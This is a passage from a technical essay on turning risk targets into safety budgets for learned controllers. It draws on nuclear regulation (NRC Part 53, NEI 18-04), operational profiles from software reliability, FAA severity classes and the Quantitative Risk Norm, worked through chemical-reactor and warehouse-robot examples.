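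Regulators don't expect a complete list of accident scenarios. The NRC (2026) agreed with a public comment, which quoted a National Academy of Engineering report, that new ones will always turn up. Its new reactor rule, Part 53, requires a systematic search for events, including human errors, equipment failures and external hazards. *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements* (eCFR) also requires owners to update the analysis at least every five years. For the chemical reactor, the engineer can hold back part of F for unlisted events, but can't calculate how much is enough.

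Combinations of emergencies are also easy to miss. The sum treats every emergency as separate, but the power may fail while the controller is dealing with a fast flow. If the two are independent and each lasts an hour, they overlap about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, and a controller that always fails when they overlap uses nearly a quarter of F. If each lasts a day, overlaps alone could reach five times F, so episode length does matter a little.

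### When the controller changes the frequencies

So far the frequencies have been fixed inputs. This is reasonable for a controller that acts only in emergencies, but not for one that also runs the reactor the rest of the time. Suppose the controller learns to feed ingredients faster to increase output, and the extra wear makes the feed valve stick open twice a year instead of once. The conditional failure probabilities are unchanged, so every budget is still met, but the yearly total rises from 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. Training episodes that start with the valve already stuck cannot show this increase.

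One remedy is to train on ordinary operation as well and charge a cost whenever an initiating event occurs. The charge for event i should be the controller's conditional failure probability for that event, P_i. If N_i is the number of times the event occurs in an operating period of Y years, the constraint becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i N_i P_i\right]\le F\,Y$$

A policy that doubles the number of stuck valves now incurs twice the cost for them. The engineer still has to check that the emergency episodes start in realistic conditions. A reactor running at high output is hotter when the valve sticks, so a P_i measured at normal output would be too low.

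A shared cause for the demand and the failure to respond is more dangerous. According to the IEC text reproduced by Omron, the demand-rate formula holds only if the protection is adequately independent of the equipment and its ordinary control system, whose failures create the demands. When one learned controller does both jobs, it may misread a temperature, feed the reactor too fast, and then fail to respond because it still misreads the temperature. If one fast flow in 1,000 begins this way and the controller fails to respond each time, the result is 10⁻³ runaway reactions per year, ten times F. A separate protective system with its own sensors would restore much of the independence.

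### What Part 53 uses its objectives for

The NRC published Part 53 in March 2026 as an optional route to a reactor licence. The binding sentence, in eCFR's *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, requires the analysis to include comprehensive risk metrics that satisfy objectives acceptable to the NRC, but gives no number. These metrics approximate the plant's total risk, much like the sum over initiating events. One commenter asked for a figure for acceptable risk, but the NRC kept the choice open, partly because some designs, such as molten salt reactors, have no core that can be "damaged" in the usual sense.

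When the NRC proposed the rule in 2024, it described the objectives as indicative values, set in advance, that help designers choose equipment and operating procedures and set reliability goals for them. It said the objectives represent "acceptable risks, not acceptable deaths". Meeting them alone doesn't show that a plant is safe enough, because the rule also has fixed criteria for certain accidents and requires several layers of defence.

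Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticises the rule for leaving "safe enough" undefined and predicts that most applicants will fall back on established benchmarks. The NRC denies that they will have to, but the prediction still seems plausible, because the NRC names its old health objectives as one acceptable choice and admits that developing alternatives has taken a lot of time and money in the past.

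According to the final rule, as quoted in K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the objectives "do not constitute a real-time requirement". They are likely to be averages over a period such as a year, and in that respect they resemble the expected cost in a CMDP more than a limit on every step.

As Callan warned, a yearly average can hide periods of higher risk. According to *Loss of Offsite Power 2009 Update*, reactors lose offsite power 0.171 times per year of shutdown, six times the rate during operation. A plant shut down for a tenth of the year would have about 40 percent of its offsite power losses during that time. The NRC says plants use other risk assessment techniques for short-term arrangements during maintenance. An engineer who derives a controller's budgets from a yearly objective would also need a separate limit for the shutdown weeks.

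## Which mix of episodes does the budget refer to?

The warehouse robot's budget of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ is an average over deliveries, so its meaning depends on which deliveries are included. A night delivery through empty aisles is safer than one during stocktaking, when people kneel between the shelves. The same policy can therefore meet the budget in one warehouse and exceed it in another. The engineer has to specify the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the situations a system encounters in use, before anyone can read the budget as a failure rate.

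### A concept from software testing

The operational profile comes from software reliability engineering, the field that estimates how often programs fail. John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories and two co-authors developed it in a 1987 book. According to Musa's *The Operational Profile* (1996), the profile was originally meant to make tests as realistic as possible, so that measured reliability would reflect actual use.

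In the procedure that *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) describes, engineers list a program's inputs with their relative frequencies, then choose test cases in the same proportions. They test until they can conclude, at the required confidence level, that the failure rate is low enough. To check a supplier's reliability claim, a customer draws the tests from an input profile that both sides have agreed on.

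For a learned controller, the natural counterpart of a program's input is a whole episode. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) explains that software engineers may already count everything a program with memory has received since its last restart as one "input". The robot's profile therefore covers the start states and the surroundings, such as the lighting and the number of people nearby.

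The mix of episodes depends on how often each condition occurs, so a list of permitted conditions is not enough to specify it. Makers of automated cars, for example, specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that this amounts to an operational profile without the probabilities.

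With the probabilities, the overall failure probability is a weighted sum. Let p_k be the share of episodes of kind k, and P_k the probability that an episode of that kind contains a dangerous failure. Then

$$P(\text{failure})=\sum_k p_k P_k$$

Zhao and colleagues use this sum to calculate the probability that a car fails in a randomly selected driving scenario. To get an hourly rate, the engineer divides that probability by the average episode length in hours, which must come from the same profile.

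### Ordinary and hard deliveries

Suppose the robot fails in 10⁻⁸ of ordinary deliveries and in 10⁻⁵ of hard ones, such as those during stocktaking, and every delivery takes ten minutes. The table shows how the share of hard deliveries changes the result for an unchanged policy.

| Share of hard deliveries | Failures per delivery | Failures per hour | Part of all failures due to hard deliveries |
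|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | None |
| 0.067% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 40% |
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 50% |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 91% |

The robot just meets its target when one delivery in 1,500 is hard. At 144 deliveries a day, that is about one hard delivery every ten days. If the warehouse has one or two hard deliveries a day, the failure rate is more than six times the target, and it would exceed the target even if the policy never failed in ordinary deliveries.

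### Training on a different mix

As with the chemical reactor's burst pipes, the engineer would probably oversample hard deliveries in training, perhaps using them for half of all episodes. The average cost during training would then be the average over a mix with more hard deliveries than the real warehouse has.

This error can go in either direction. Compare the policy above with one that has learned to handle hard deliveries extremely well but is worse at ordinary ones:

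| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability, ordinary deliveries | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Failure probability, hard deliveries | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Average in training (50% hard) | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Average in the warehouse (0.1% hard) | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

The training average overstates the first policy's failure probability by a factor of 250. It understates the second policy's by nearly half, so the second policy meets the budget in training but exceeds it in the warehouse.

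To correct the average, the engineer multiplies the cost of each failure by p_k/q_k, where q_k is the share of kind k in training:

$$\sum_k q_k\,\frac{p_k}{q_k}\,P_k=\sum_k p_k P_k$$

This is importance sampling, which Zhao and colleagues recommend when test scenarios don't follow the profile. A failure in a hard delivery now counts as 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.002, toward the budget, and one in an ordinary delivery counts as 0.999 ÷ 0.5, or about 2. The budget stays at 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. The correction works only if training includes every kind of situation that occurs in use, because weighting can't correct for situations that never appear in training.

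Musa and Ackerman used a simpler correction. They divided the measured failure rate by a "test-compression factor", 2 in their example, because their testers brought out failures faster by not repeating similar cases. A single factor is risky for a policy that is still learning, because the right factor depends on the policy. It is 250 for the first policy in the table and about one half for the second.

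Reweighting also leaves the estimate for ordinary deliveries as uncertain as before. In ten million training episodes, half of them hard, the first policy would fail about 50 times in hard deliveries and probably never in ordinary ones. The weighted estimate would then be about 10⁻⁸, half the true value. A single failure in an ordinary delivery would raise it to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, about ten times the true value.

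### A profile for a learned underwater robot

Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, combined an operational profile with a mathematical check of the runs from each start state. Their robot was a BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle that had learned to dock in a cage.

The check begins with a box around a start state, large enough to contain the vehicle's true state despite sensor errors. A program then calculates, step by step, a region that contains every state the vehicle could reach from that box, by passing a polynomial and an error interval through the policy's neural network. If the region never touches the cage, every run from the box is free of collisions. Otherwise the box counts as unsafe, even though a real vehicle might have got through, because the calculated region is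 always somewhat too large.

The second stage estimates the failure probability by adding up the weights of the unsafe boxes. Each box is one kind of episode, and its weight is the probability of that kind under the profile.

With POLAR, an existing tool for the first stage, the error intervals grew so quickly that almost every box looked unsafe. The team got tighter regions by skipping the approximation wherever a neuron was fully on or fully off. This also cut the average computing time from 129 to 6.7 seconds.

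Dong and colleagues applied the method to 500 start states in a simulation built from data collected in a water tank. As intended, the method gave a more pessimistic result than ordinary simulation of single runs. The vehicle's reliability was low, which they attribute to training it with a reward that favoured fast docking and left out safety.

The profile is the weaker half of this work. The team started the vehicle at random points and used the resulting distribution as the profile. They checked that the distribution settled as they added samples, but this doesn't show that real missions would start from the same places. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents an earlier method for image classifiers that estimates the profile from collected operational data, which is closer to what Musa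 had in mind.

For the warehouse robot, the boxes that fail the check could have a combined weight of at most 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. With 500 boxes of equal weight, a single unsafe box contributes 2 × 10⁻³. The method also needs a complete model of the surroundings, which for this robot would include the people.

### When the profile is uncertain

An engineer rarely knows the shares p_k exactly. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) account for this uncertainty when estimating the probability of failure on demand for a team of language-model agents. The agents look up a chemical on the European Chemicals Agency's website and return its official hazard statements. Each chemical lookup is one demand, and any difference from the agency's list is a failure.

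The experiment covered the final step, in which three models separately read images of the web page and a majority vote decided each hazard statement. The team submitted nine chemicals ten times to each model and excluded three of the 270 calls because of server errors. GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed in 7 of 87 runs, and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 90.

The team divided the chemicals into those with one hazard statement and those with several, and assumed that they made up 20 and 80 percent of demands. For each model and each kind of chemical, they calculated a range of failure probabilities by repeating a Bayesian estimate under 32 different starting assumptions. They then combined the ranges, treating the models' failures as independent and assuming that the voting step itself fails once in 1,000 demands. The weighted sum gave the following ranges:

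| Configuration | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Majority vote, with 5% to 35% single-statement chemicals | 2.9% to 6.7% |

The last row shows that an uncertain profile widens the range for the vote from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, so most of the width still comes from limited evidence about the models.

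Even that evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The calculation treats every call as independent, but ten calls about the same chemical are nearly repeats of one another. When the team counted each chemical once, the range for the vote widened to 4.8–40.7 percent. The underlying method, by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, also assumes that each task starts without memory of earlier ones.

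The finding that the profile matters less than the models wouldn't hold for the warehouse robot. If the share of hard episodes changes by δ, the average failure probability changes by δ times the difference in failure probability between hard and ordinary episodes. In the chemical task, that difference is a few percentage points, about as large as the average itself. The robot's hard deliveries fail 1,000 times as often as its ordinary ones, so a one-percentage-point error in their share changes the average several-fold.

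Tunctürk and colleagues also give a formula for estimating the profile from a log of real use, though they didn't need it for their assumed shares. If m_k of M logged demands are of kind k, the expected share lies in the range

$$\frac{m_k}{M+s}\le\mathbb{E}[p_k]\le\frac{m_k+s}{M+s}$$

where s is the weight of the starting assumption, measured in demands. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 deliveries in its first week and none is hard. With s = 1, the expected share of hard deliveries is between 0 and 0.1 percent, which puts the failure probability between 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ and 2.0 × 10⁻⁸. The budget lies inside this range, so a week's log can't settle whether the robot meets it.

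The formula limits only the expected share, and the true share could be higher. If 0.3 percent of deliveries were hard, there would still be a 5 percent chance of a week without any, and the failure probability would be 4.0 × 10⁻⁸.

### Agreed probabilities in aviation

Aircraft manufacturers avoid much of this estimation. An appendix to the FAA circular lists probabilities for weather and other conditions, which a manufacturer may use without further justification. Some conditions have two values from different sources:

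| Condition | Guidance or in-service observation | Studies by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswind above 20 knots at takeoff or landing | 10⁻² per flight | 3 × 10⁻³ per flight |
| Headwind above 25 knots at takeoff or landing | 10⁻² per flight | 5 × 10⁻³ per flight |
| Flight condition that requires a stall warning | 10⁻² per flight | 4 × 10⁻⁶ per flight |
| Flight condition that results in a stall | 10⁻⁵ per flight | 5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight |

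The two values for crosswind differ by a factor of three, which matters little when the target is given only to an order of magnitude, but the values for stall warning differ by a factor of 2,500. For some conditions, such as air colder than −70 °C, the FAA has no accepted data, and a manufacturer who wants to use a probability below 1 has to justify it.

An agreed number makes two designs comparable and keeps a manufacturer from choosing a convenient profile. But it doesn't describe any particular airline, and an airline based at a windy airport will meet strong crosswinds more often.

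The FAA says engineers should usually set the probability of a condition to 1 if the airplane is specifically designed to handle it, such as landing in very poor visibility. The airplane then has to meet its target as if every flight involved that condition. For the warehouse robot, this rule would limit the failure probability to 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ in hard deliveries too, which is 600 times lower than the policy achieves.

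A less drastic option is for the robot's maker and the warehouse to agree to assume a deliberately high share of hard deliveries, say 1 percent. If ordinary deliveries still fail at 10⁻⁸, the limit for hard ones becomes 6.8 × 10⁻⁷. The policy would have to fail 15 times less often on hard deliveries, but it would then meet the target as long as their true share stayed below 1 percent.

The FAA also warns engineers to check that a condition and a system failure are independent before multiplying their probabilities. A learned policy's errors usually depend on the conditions. Multiplying the robot's average failure probability of 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ by the 0.1 percent share of hard deliveries gives 2 × 10⁻¹¹ as the probability that a delivery is hard and fails. The correct figure is 10⁻⁸, because about half of all failures occur in hard deliveries.

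### When the policy changes the profile

A pilot's choices have little effect on how often the wind blows, but a robot's policy can affect how often it meets people, much as the chemical reactor's controller affected how often its feed valve stuck. If a delivery counts as hard when the robot drives through the packing area, a policy that discovers a shortcut there could raise the share of hard deliveries from 0.1 to 1 percent. The weights in the sum now depend on the policy π:

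$$P(\text{failure})=\sum_k p_k(\pi)\,P_k(\pi)$$

Engineers can avoid part of the problem if they define each kind of episode by facts settled before the robot moves, such as the time of day and the destination. The choice of route then affects only P_k, which the simulator measures. The underwater study does this, since its profile covers start states and the policy determines everything after that.

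This doesn't help when people adapt to the robot. Workers who notice that it always stops may start stepping in front of it. If an improved policy halves both failure probabilities, but the workers' confidence triples the share of hard deliveries to 0.3 percent, the overall failure probability is again 2.0 × 10⁻⁸, although a simulator with a fixed profile would show it halved.

One remedy is to keep measuring the profile after deployment. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes counting the situations that running systems meet, adding the new counts to the old ones, and pooling data from many systems to speed up the process. A long record makes the estimate slow to react to change. If 0.1 percent of a fleet's first 100,000 deliveries were hard and the share then jumps to 1 percent, the estimate after another 10,000 deliveries is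 still only 0.18 percent. Counting only recent deliveries would reveal the change sooner but make the estimate noisier.

A changed profile also makes past safe operation weaker evidence of future safety. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an automated car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In its numerical example, adverse scenarios fall from 14 to 9 percent, and an assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. On these assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide as much evidence as about 120 such summer scenarios. The confidence figure is a judgement, and fewer adverse scenarios don't guarantee fewer failures if, for example, the car handles low sun badly.

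In that example the car's software stays the same, and the method doesn't yet cover software changes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) likewise restricts its results to periods between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment. Retraining the warehouse robot can change both its failure probabilities and the situations it meets. The engineer would then need to re-estimate the profile by testing the new policy among real workers before interpreting the budget as a failure rate again.

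## Can one budget replace a table of severities?

So far, every dangerous failure of the warehouse robot has had a cost of 1, whether the robot bumps someone's shin or crushes them against a shelf. Aviation and nuclear engineers grade accidents by severity and allow the worse ones less often. A cost function can also assign higher costs to worse accidents, but a single budget on the total cost doesn't limit each grade separately.

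### The aviation table

The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes. The limits are average probabilities per flight hour:

| Class | Typical effects | Required probability term | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
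| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

Each step in severity from minor to catastrophic makes the limit 100 times stricter. The terms in the third column are also defined in words. A probable condition will occur at least once in the life of each airplane, while an extremely improbable one should never occur in the life of the whole fleet. Manufacturers don't have to calculate anything for minor conditions, because the FAA regards common industry practice as good enough.

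The number of severity classes is partly a convention. The FAA's 1982 circular had three, and its "essential" class covered both major and hazardous conditions. European regulators treated the two as separate classes, and the FAA did the same in 2024.

### Frequency-consequence curves

In a table, the allowed failure rate jumps at the boundaries between classes. A failure condition that kills one passenger can be classed as hazardous, while one that kills two is catastrophic and has to be 100 times rarer. A frequency-consequence curve avoids these jumps by giving every size of accident its own frequency limit.

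According to the NRC's history of its safety goals, F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority suggested a criterion of this kind for reactors in 1967. He measured the consequence of an accident by how much radioactive iodine it released. Around 1980, engineers at the reactor company General Atomics proposed similar "limit lines" for radiation dose, deaths and property damage. Of their two lines for deaths, one allowed 100 eventual cancer deaths at a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, and the other allowed 0.1 at the same frequency.

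The current American version comes from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, whose guidance for new reactor designs is known as NEI 18-04. As NEI (2019) describes the method, analysts group similar accident sequences into families. They then plot the frequency of each family against the dose at the plant's boundary over the 30 days after a release begins. The target curve runs through four anchor points, joined by straight lines on logarithmic scales:

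| Frequency per plant-year | Dose (rem) | Frequency × dose (rem per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10⁻² | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 25 | 0.0025 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 750 | 0.0004 |

The last column falls by a factor of about 270 because the curve was deliberately made stricter for large accidents. The column would be constant if only the expected dose mattered. Between the last two points, a dose ten times larger has to be about 36 times rarer. A cost function proportional to dose would therefore allow large accidents far more often than the curve does.

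The curve applies to one family of accidents at a time, so a plant with many families could stay under it for each one and still have a high total risk. NEI therefore adds cumulative targets. The total frequency of doses above 0.1 rem must not exceed once a year, and the plant as a whole must meet the NRC's two health objectives. NEI also says the curve isn't a pass-fail boundary. The NRC endorsed the method with clarifications in 2020, but cautions that the curve doesn't show regulatory limits.

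### Folding the classes into one cost

Suppose an engineer wants a single budget that reproduces the aviation table, and for simplicity treats each limit as a cap on the whole class. The engineer charges 1 for a minor event, 10 for a major one, 100 for a hazardous one and 1,000 for a catastrophe. When every class is at its limit, the expected cost per hour is

$$1\times10^{-3}+10\times10^{-5}+100\times10^{-7}+1000\times10^{-9}\approx1.1\times10^{-3}$$

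About 90 percent of this budget comes from minor events, but a policy can use that share for catastrophes instead. A policy that causes only catastrophes stays within the budget at 1.1 × 10⁻³ ÷ 1,000 = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ catastrophes per hour, about 1,100 times the limit for catastrophes.

A less extreme policy can also cause trouble. Suppose smoother braking cuts minor events from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per hour. This frees 9 × 10⁻⁴ of the budget, enough to allow catastrophes at 900 times their permitted rate. If smoother braking also lengthens the stopping distance, the policy may well use some of the freed budget.

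The weights here rise tenfold from class to class while the limits fall a hundredfold. The engineer can instead make the weights inversely proportional to the limits, which gives 1, 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000. Each class then contributes 10⁻³ to a budget of 4 × 10⁻³, and no class can exceed its limit by more than a factor of four:

| Class | Limit per hour | Highest rate, weights 1 to 1,000 | Highest rate, inverse weights |
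|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ (1.1 times the limit) | 4 × 10⁻³ (4 times) |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ (11 times) | 4 × 10⁻⁵ (4 times) |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ (110 times) | 4 × 10⁻⁷ (4 times) |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ (1,100 times) | 4 × 10⁻⁹ (4 times) |

No other weights do better. Let class i have limit L_i and weight w_i, and let the budget B be the sum of all the w_i L_i. If class j uses the whole budget, it exceeds its limit by the factor

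$$\frac{B}{w_jL_j}=\frac{\sum_i w_iL_i}{w_jL_j}$$

With m classes, at least one contributes no more than 1/m of the budget, so its factor is at least m. Inverse weights make all contributions equal, so every class has a factor of exactly m.

To rule out any excess, the engineer has to shrink the budget to the smallest single contribution:

$$B\le\min_j\, w_jL_j$$

With the weights 1 to 1,000, the smallest contribution is the catastrophic one, 10⁻⁶. A budget of 10⁻⁶ enforces all four limits, but it also restricts minor events to 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousandth of what the table allows. With inverse weights, the budget only has to shrink from 4 × 10⁻³ to 10⁻³, but it still rejects some acceptable policies, such as one that uses 30 percent of each limit.

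A fourfold excess is not far above what the FAA accepts, which is up to three times the limit for the two most severe classes. Pooling can allow a much larger excess, because the FAA's limits apply to each failure condition. If an airplane's 100 catastrophic conditions shared one budget, one of them could reach 100 times its limit. The original Concorde standard pooled its budget this way, with a single figure of 10⁻⁷ for all catastrophic conditions together.

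### One budget per class

The obvious alternative is to give each class its own cost function and its own budget. A CMDP can have any number of constraints. Xu, Lang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, write the problem as

$$\max_\pi J_0(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_i(\pi)\le d_i,\quad i=1,\dots,p$$

where J₀ is the expected return, J_i is the expected cost of type i and d_i is its budget. If the aviation limits applied to the warehouse robot, its ten-minute deliveries would have budgets of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

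The episode can no longer end at the first failure, because a serious accident that follows a minor bump would not be counted. A binary variable in the state can still record the first failure, but each severity class needs its own variable.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines several costs with several rewards. It counts a policy as safe only if every cost is within its own threshold. Among the safe policies, its method searches for those where no reward can rise without another falling. It may trade speed against energy use, for instance, but a low rate of bruises can't compensate for a high rate of deaths.

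Most algorithms for such problems use Lagrange multipliers. The program maximises

$$J_0(\pi)-\sum_i\mu_i\left(J_i(\pi)-d_i\right)$$

and adjusts the multipliers μ_i as it goes. Each one rises while its class is over budget and falls, though never below zero, while the class is under. At any moment this is another weighted sum of costs. The difference is that the weights keep changing in response to each class's own limit, whereas the engineer's weights of 1 to 1,000 were fixed in advance.

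For a single constraint, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that this procedure solves the original problem if at least one policy is strictly safe. With several constraints, a single policy must be strictly under every budget, which is harder. For example, hard braking may protect a person in front of the robot but throw its load onto someone beside it. Each budget could then be achievable alone while no policy meets both.

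Xu and colleagues enforce the budgets without multipliers. In each round, their algorithm estimates every expected cost. If every estimate is within its budget plus a small tolerance, the algorithm takes one step to increase the reward. Otherwise, it picks any cost that is over this limit and takes one step to reduce it. They prove that the shortfall in reward and the violation of the constraints both shrink as one over the square root of the number of rounds. In their experiments, the method outperformed one based on multipliers, because multipliers can be slow to relax a constraint once the policy meets it.

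Neither method works well for the rarest class. A robot at its limit has a catastrophe in one delivery out of 6 billion, so almost every training batch contains none. The constraint would then count as satisfied in Xu and colleagues' program, and the weight in a multiplier method would fall to zero. If a catastrophe occurs in a batch of 1,000 deliveries, the estimate jumps to 10⁻³, six million times the budget. A tolerance of 0.001 would also be six million times the budget. Dividing each cost by its budget makes every limit 1, but a single catastrophe then has a cost of 6 billion.

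Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, make the remaining budget part of the state. Their program excludes an action if even the safest way to continue after it has an expected cost above the remaining budget. They state that the approach can handle several types of cost by tracking a budget for each. The program learns from a fixed set of recorded data, such as the tracks of ships in the Singapore Strait. This avoids dangerous experiments, but if the data contain no catastrophes, the program has little basis for estimating their probability.

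### The Quantitative Risk Norm

A proposal for automated cars offers a partial way around the shortage of catastrophes. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, start with a set of consequence classes, such as light injury, severe injury and death, and give each class a strict limit on its frequency. They then divide all possible incidents into types and give every type a budget of its own. If f_k is the frequency of incident type k, and s_jk is the share of those incidents that end in consequence j, the budgets must satisfy

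$$\sum_k s_{jk}f_k\le F_j\quad\text{for every class } j$$

where F_j is the limit for the class. The safety requirements for the car are the limits on incident types, for example to keep collisions with pedestrians below 10 km/h under a certain frequency.

The team classifies incidents rather than dangerous situations because a list of situations for an automated car would be practically endless, and the car's own decisions affect how often it meets each one. Incident types can be defined so that every conceivable incident belongs to exactly one, which makes the list complete. A type needn't involve injury. One of the team's examples is a car that comes within a metre of a pedestrian at more than 10 km/h without touching them, which is frightening but harmless.

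To apply the method to the warehouse robot, suppose three limits replace its single target: 10⁻⁶ light injuries, 10⁻⁷ moderate injuries and 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. For slow collisions, assume the split that Warg and colleagues use as an illustration, 70 percent light and 30 percent moderate injuries. For fast collisions, assume 20 percent light injuries, 75 percent moderate injuries and 5 percent deaths.

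Only fast collisions kill, so the limit on deaths restricts them to 10⁻⁹ ÷ 0.05, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. They then cause 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ moderate injuries per hour, which leaves 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ for slow collisions and allows 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ of those:

| Consequence | From slow collisions | From fast collisions | Total per hour | Limit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light injury | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.04 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
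| Moderate injury | 0.85 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.15 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Death | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

The robot is now allowed 3 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, three times its old target for failures to stop. But the old target did not limit speed, so if all the failures it allowed were fast collisions, they would cause 5 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, five times the new limit.

The incident budgets also give training more frequent events to learn from. Fast collisions may occur in one delivery out of 300 million, which is still very rare but 20 times more common than deaths. In the simulator, the engineer can count each fast collision as 0.05 deaths against the death budget, without simulating who survives. The expected cost is the same as if the simulator drew a death at random in 5 percent of fast collisions, and the estimate is less noisy.

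This works only while the shares are correct, and a learned policy can change them. If training shifts fast collisions towards the top of their speed range, more than 5 percent will be fatal even though the number of collisions stays the same. Narrower speed bands reduce the problem. Warg and colleagues advise placing boundaries where the likelihood of severe injury rises quickly, without making the bands needlessly fine. They also require that the car can recognise each type. A separate type for pedestrians with haemophilia would be useless because no sensor can identify them.

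The budget is still pooled within each class. Warg and colleagues point out that a low total of deaths would hardly be acceptable if all of them were children because children were harder for the car to avoid. A separate cap for collisions with children would prevent this but add one more constraint. Warg and colleagues also expect objections to stating openly how many people a car may kill or injure per hour, and reply that current standards contain such numbers too, only less visibly.

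In the later paper *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues check the norm while the car is driving. They use statistical models of other road users and hidden risks to estimate the probability of each consequence, then compare the estimates with the norm and revise the car's precautions and evasive response accordingly.

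### The case for a single number

Separate caps for each severity don't rank the policies that meet all of them. If one such policy causes fewer bruises and another causes fewer broken bones, choosing between them requires deciding how many bruises count as much as one broken bone. A single weighted cost sets that ratio. It is also simpler to train on and explain, because there is only one budget to set and at most one multiplier to tune.

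The aviation limits are roughly consistent with counting deaths. A catastrophic condition that occurs at its limit and kills all 150 people on an airplane causes an expected 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per flight hour. A hazardous condition that occurs at its limit and kills one person causes 10⁻⁷. The hundredfold difference between the two limits is therefore close to what weighting every death equally would give, at least for an airplane of that size.

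Nuclear regulators have put prices on harm. In 1980, the advisory committee that proposed the first trial safety goals suggested spending up to $1 million to avert a delayed death from cancer and up to $5 million to avert an early death. To reflect aversion to large accidents, it raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths. The NRC's 1983 trial policy used $1,000 per person-rem, a unit that adds up the doses of everyone exposed. Two years later, a staff group concluded that this figure was high enough to also cover property damage outside the plant.

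The same group left out any loss of water bodies, endangered species and burial grounds beyond their economic value, because it found such losses too difficult to quantify. A single cost has to assign a number to every harm, and a harm without one counts as zero.

The committee of 1980 used prices together with caps. Its limits on accidents and deaths came first, and the prices determined whether further improvements were worth their cost. An engineer can do the same in a CMDP by subtracting weighted harm from the reward and keeping a separate budget for each class:

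$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R-\sum_i w_iC_i\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi[C_i]\le d_i\ \text{for every } i$$

Here R is the total reward of an episode and C_i is its cost in class i. The weights can now represent how bad each harm is, because the caps no longer depend on them.

Suppose the robot's reward is measured in delivery time saved, and a death counts as much as 500,000 lost hours. Without the caps, the robot would take a shortcut that saves 3 seconds per delivery and adds a 10⁻⁹ chance of killing someone, because that risk counts as only 1.8 lost seconds. The cap on deaths, 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per delivery, rules out the shortcut. Once the robot is at the cap, the weighted term still rewards further reductions in risk, but only weakly. The robot would slow down by up to 0.15 seconds per delivery to halve the remaining risk of death.

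## How much of the system's target falls on the learned controller?

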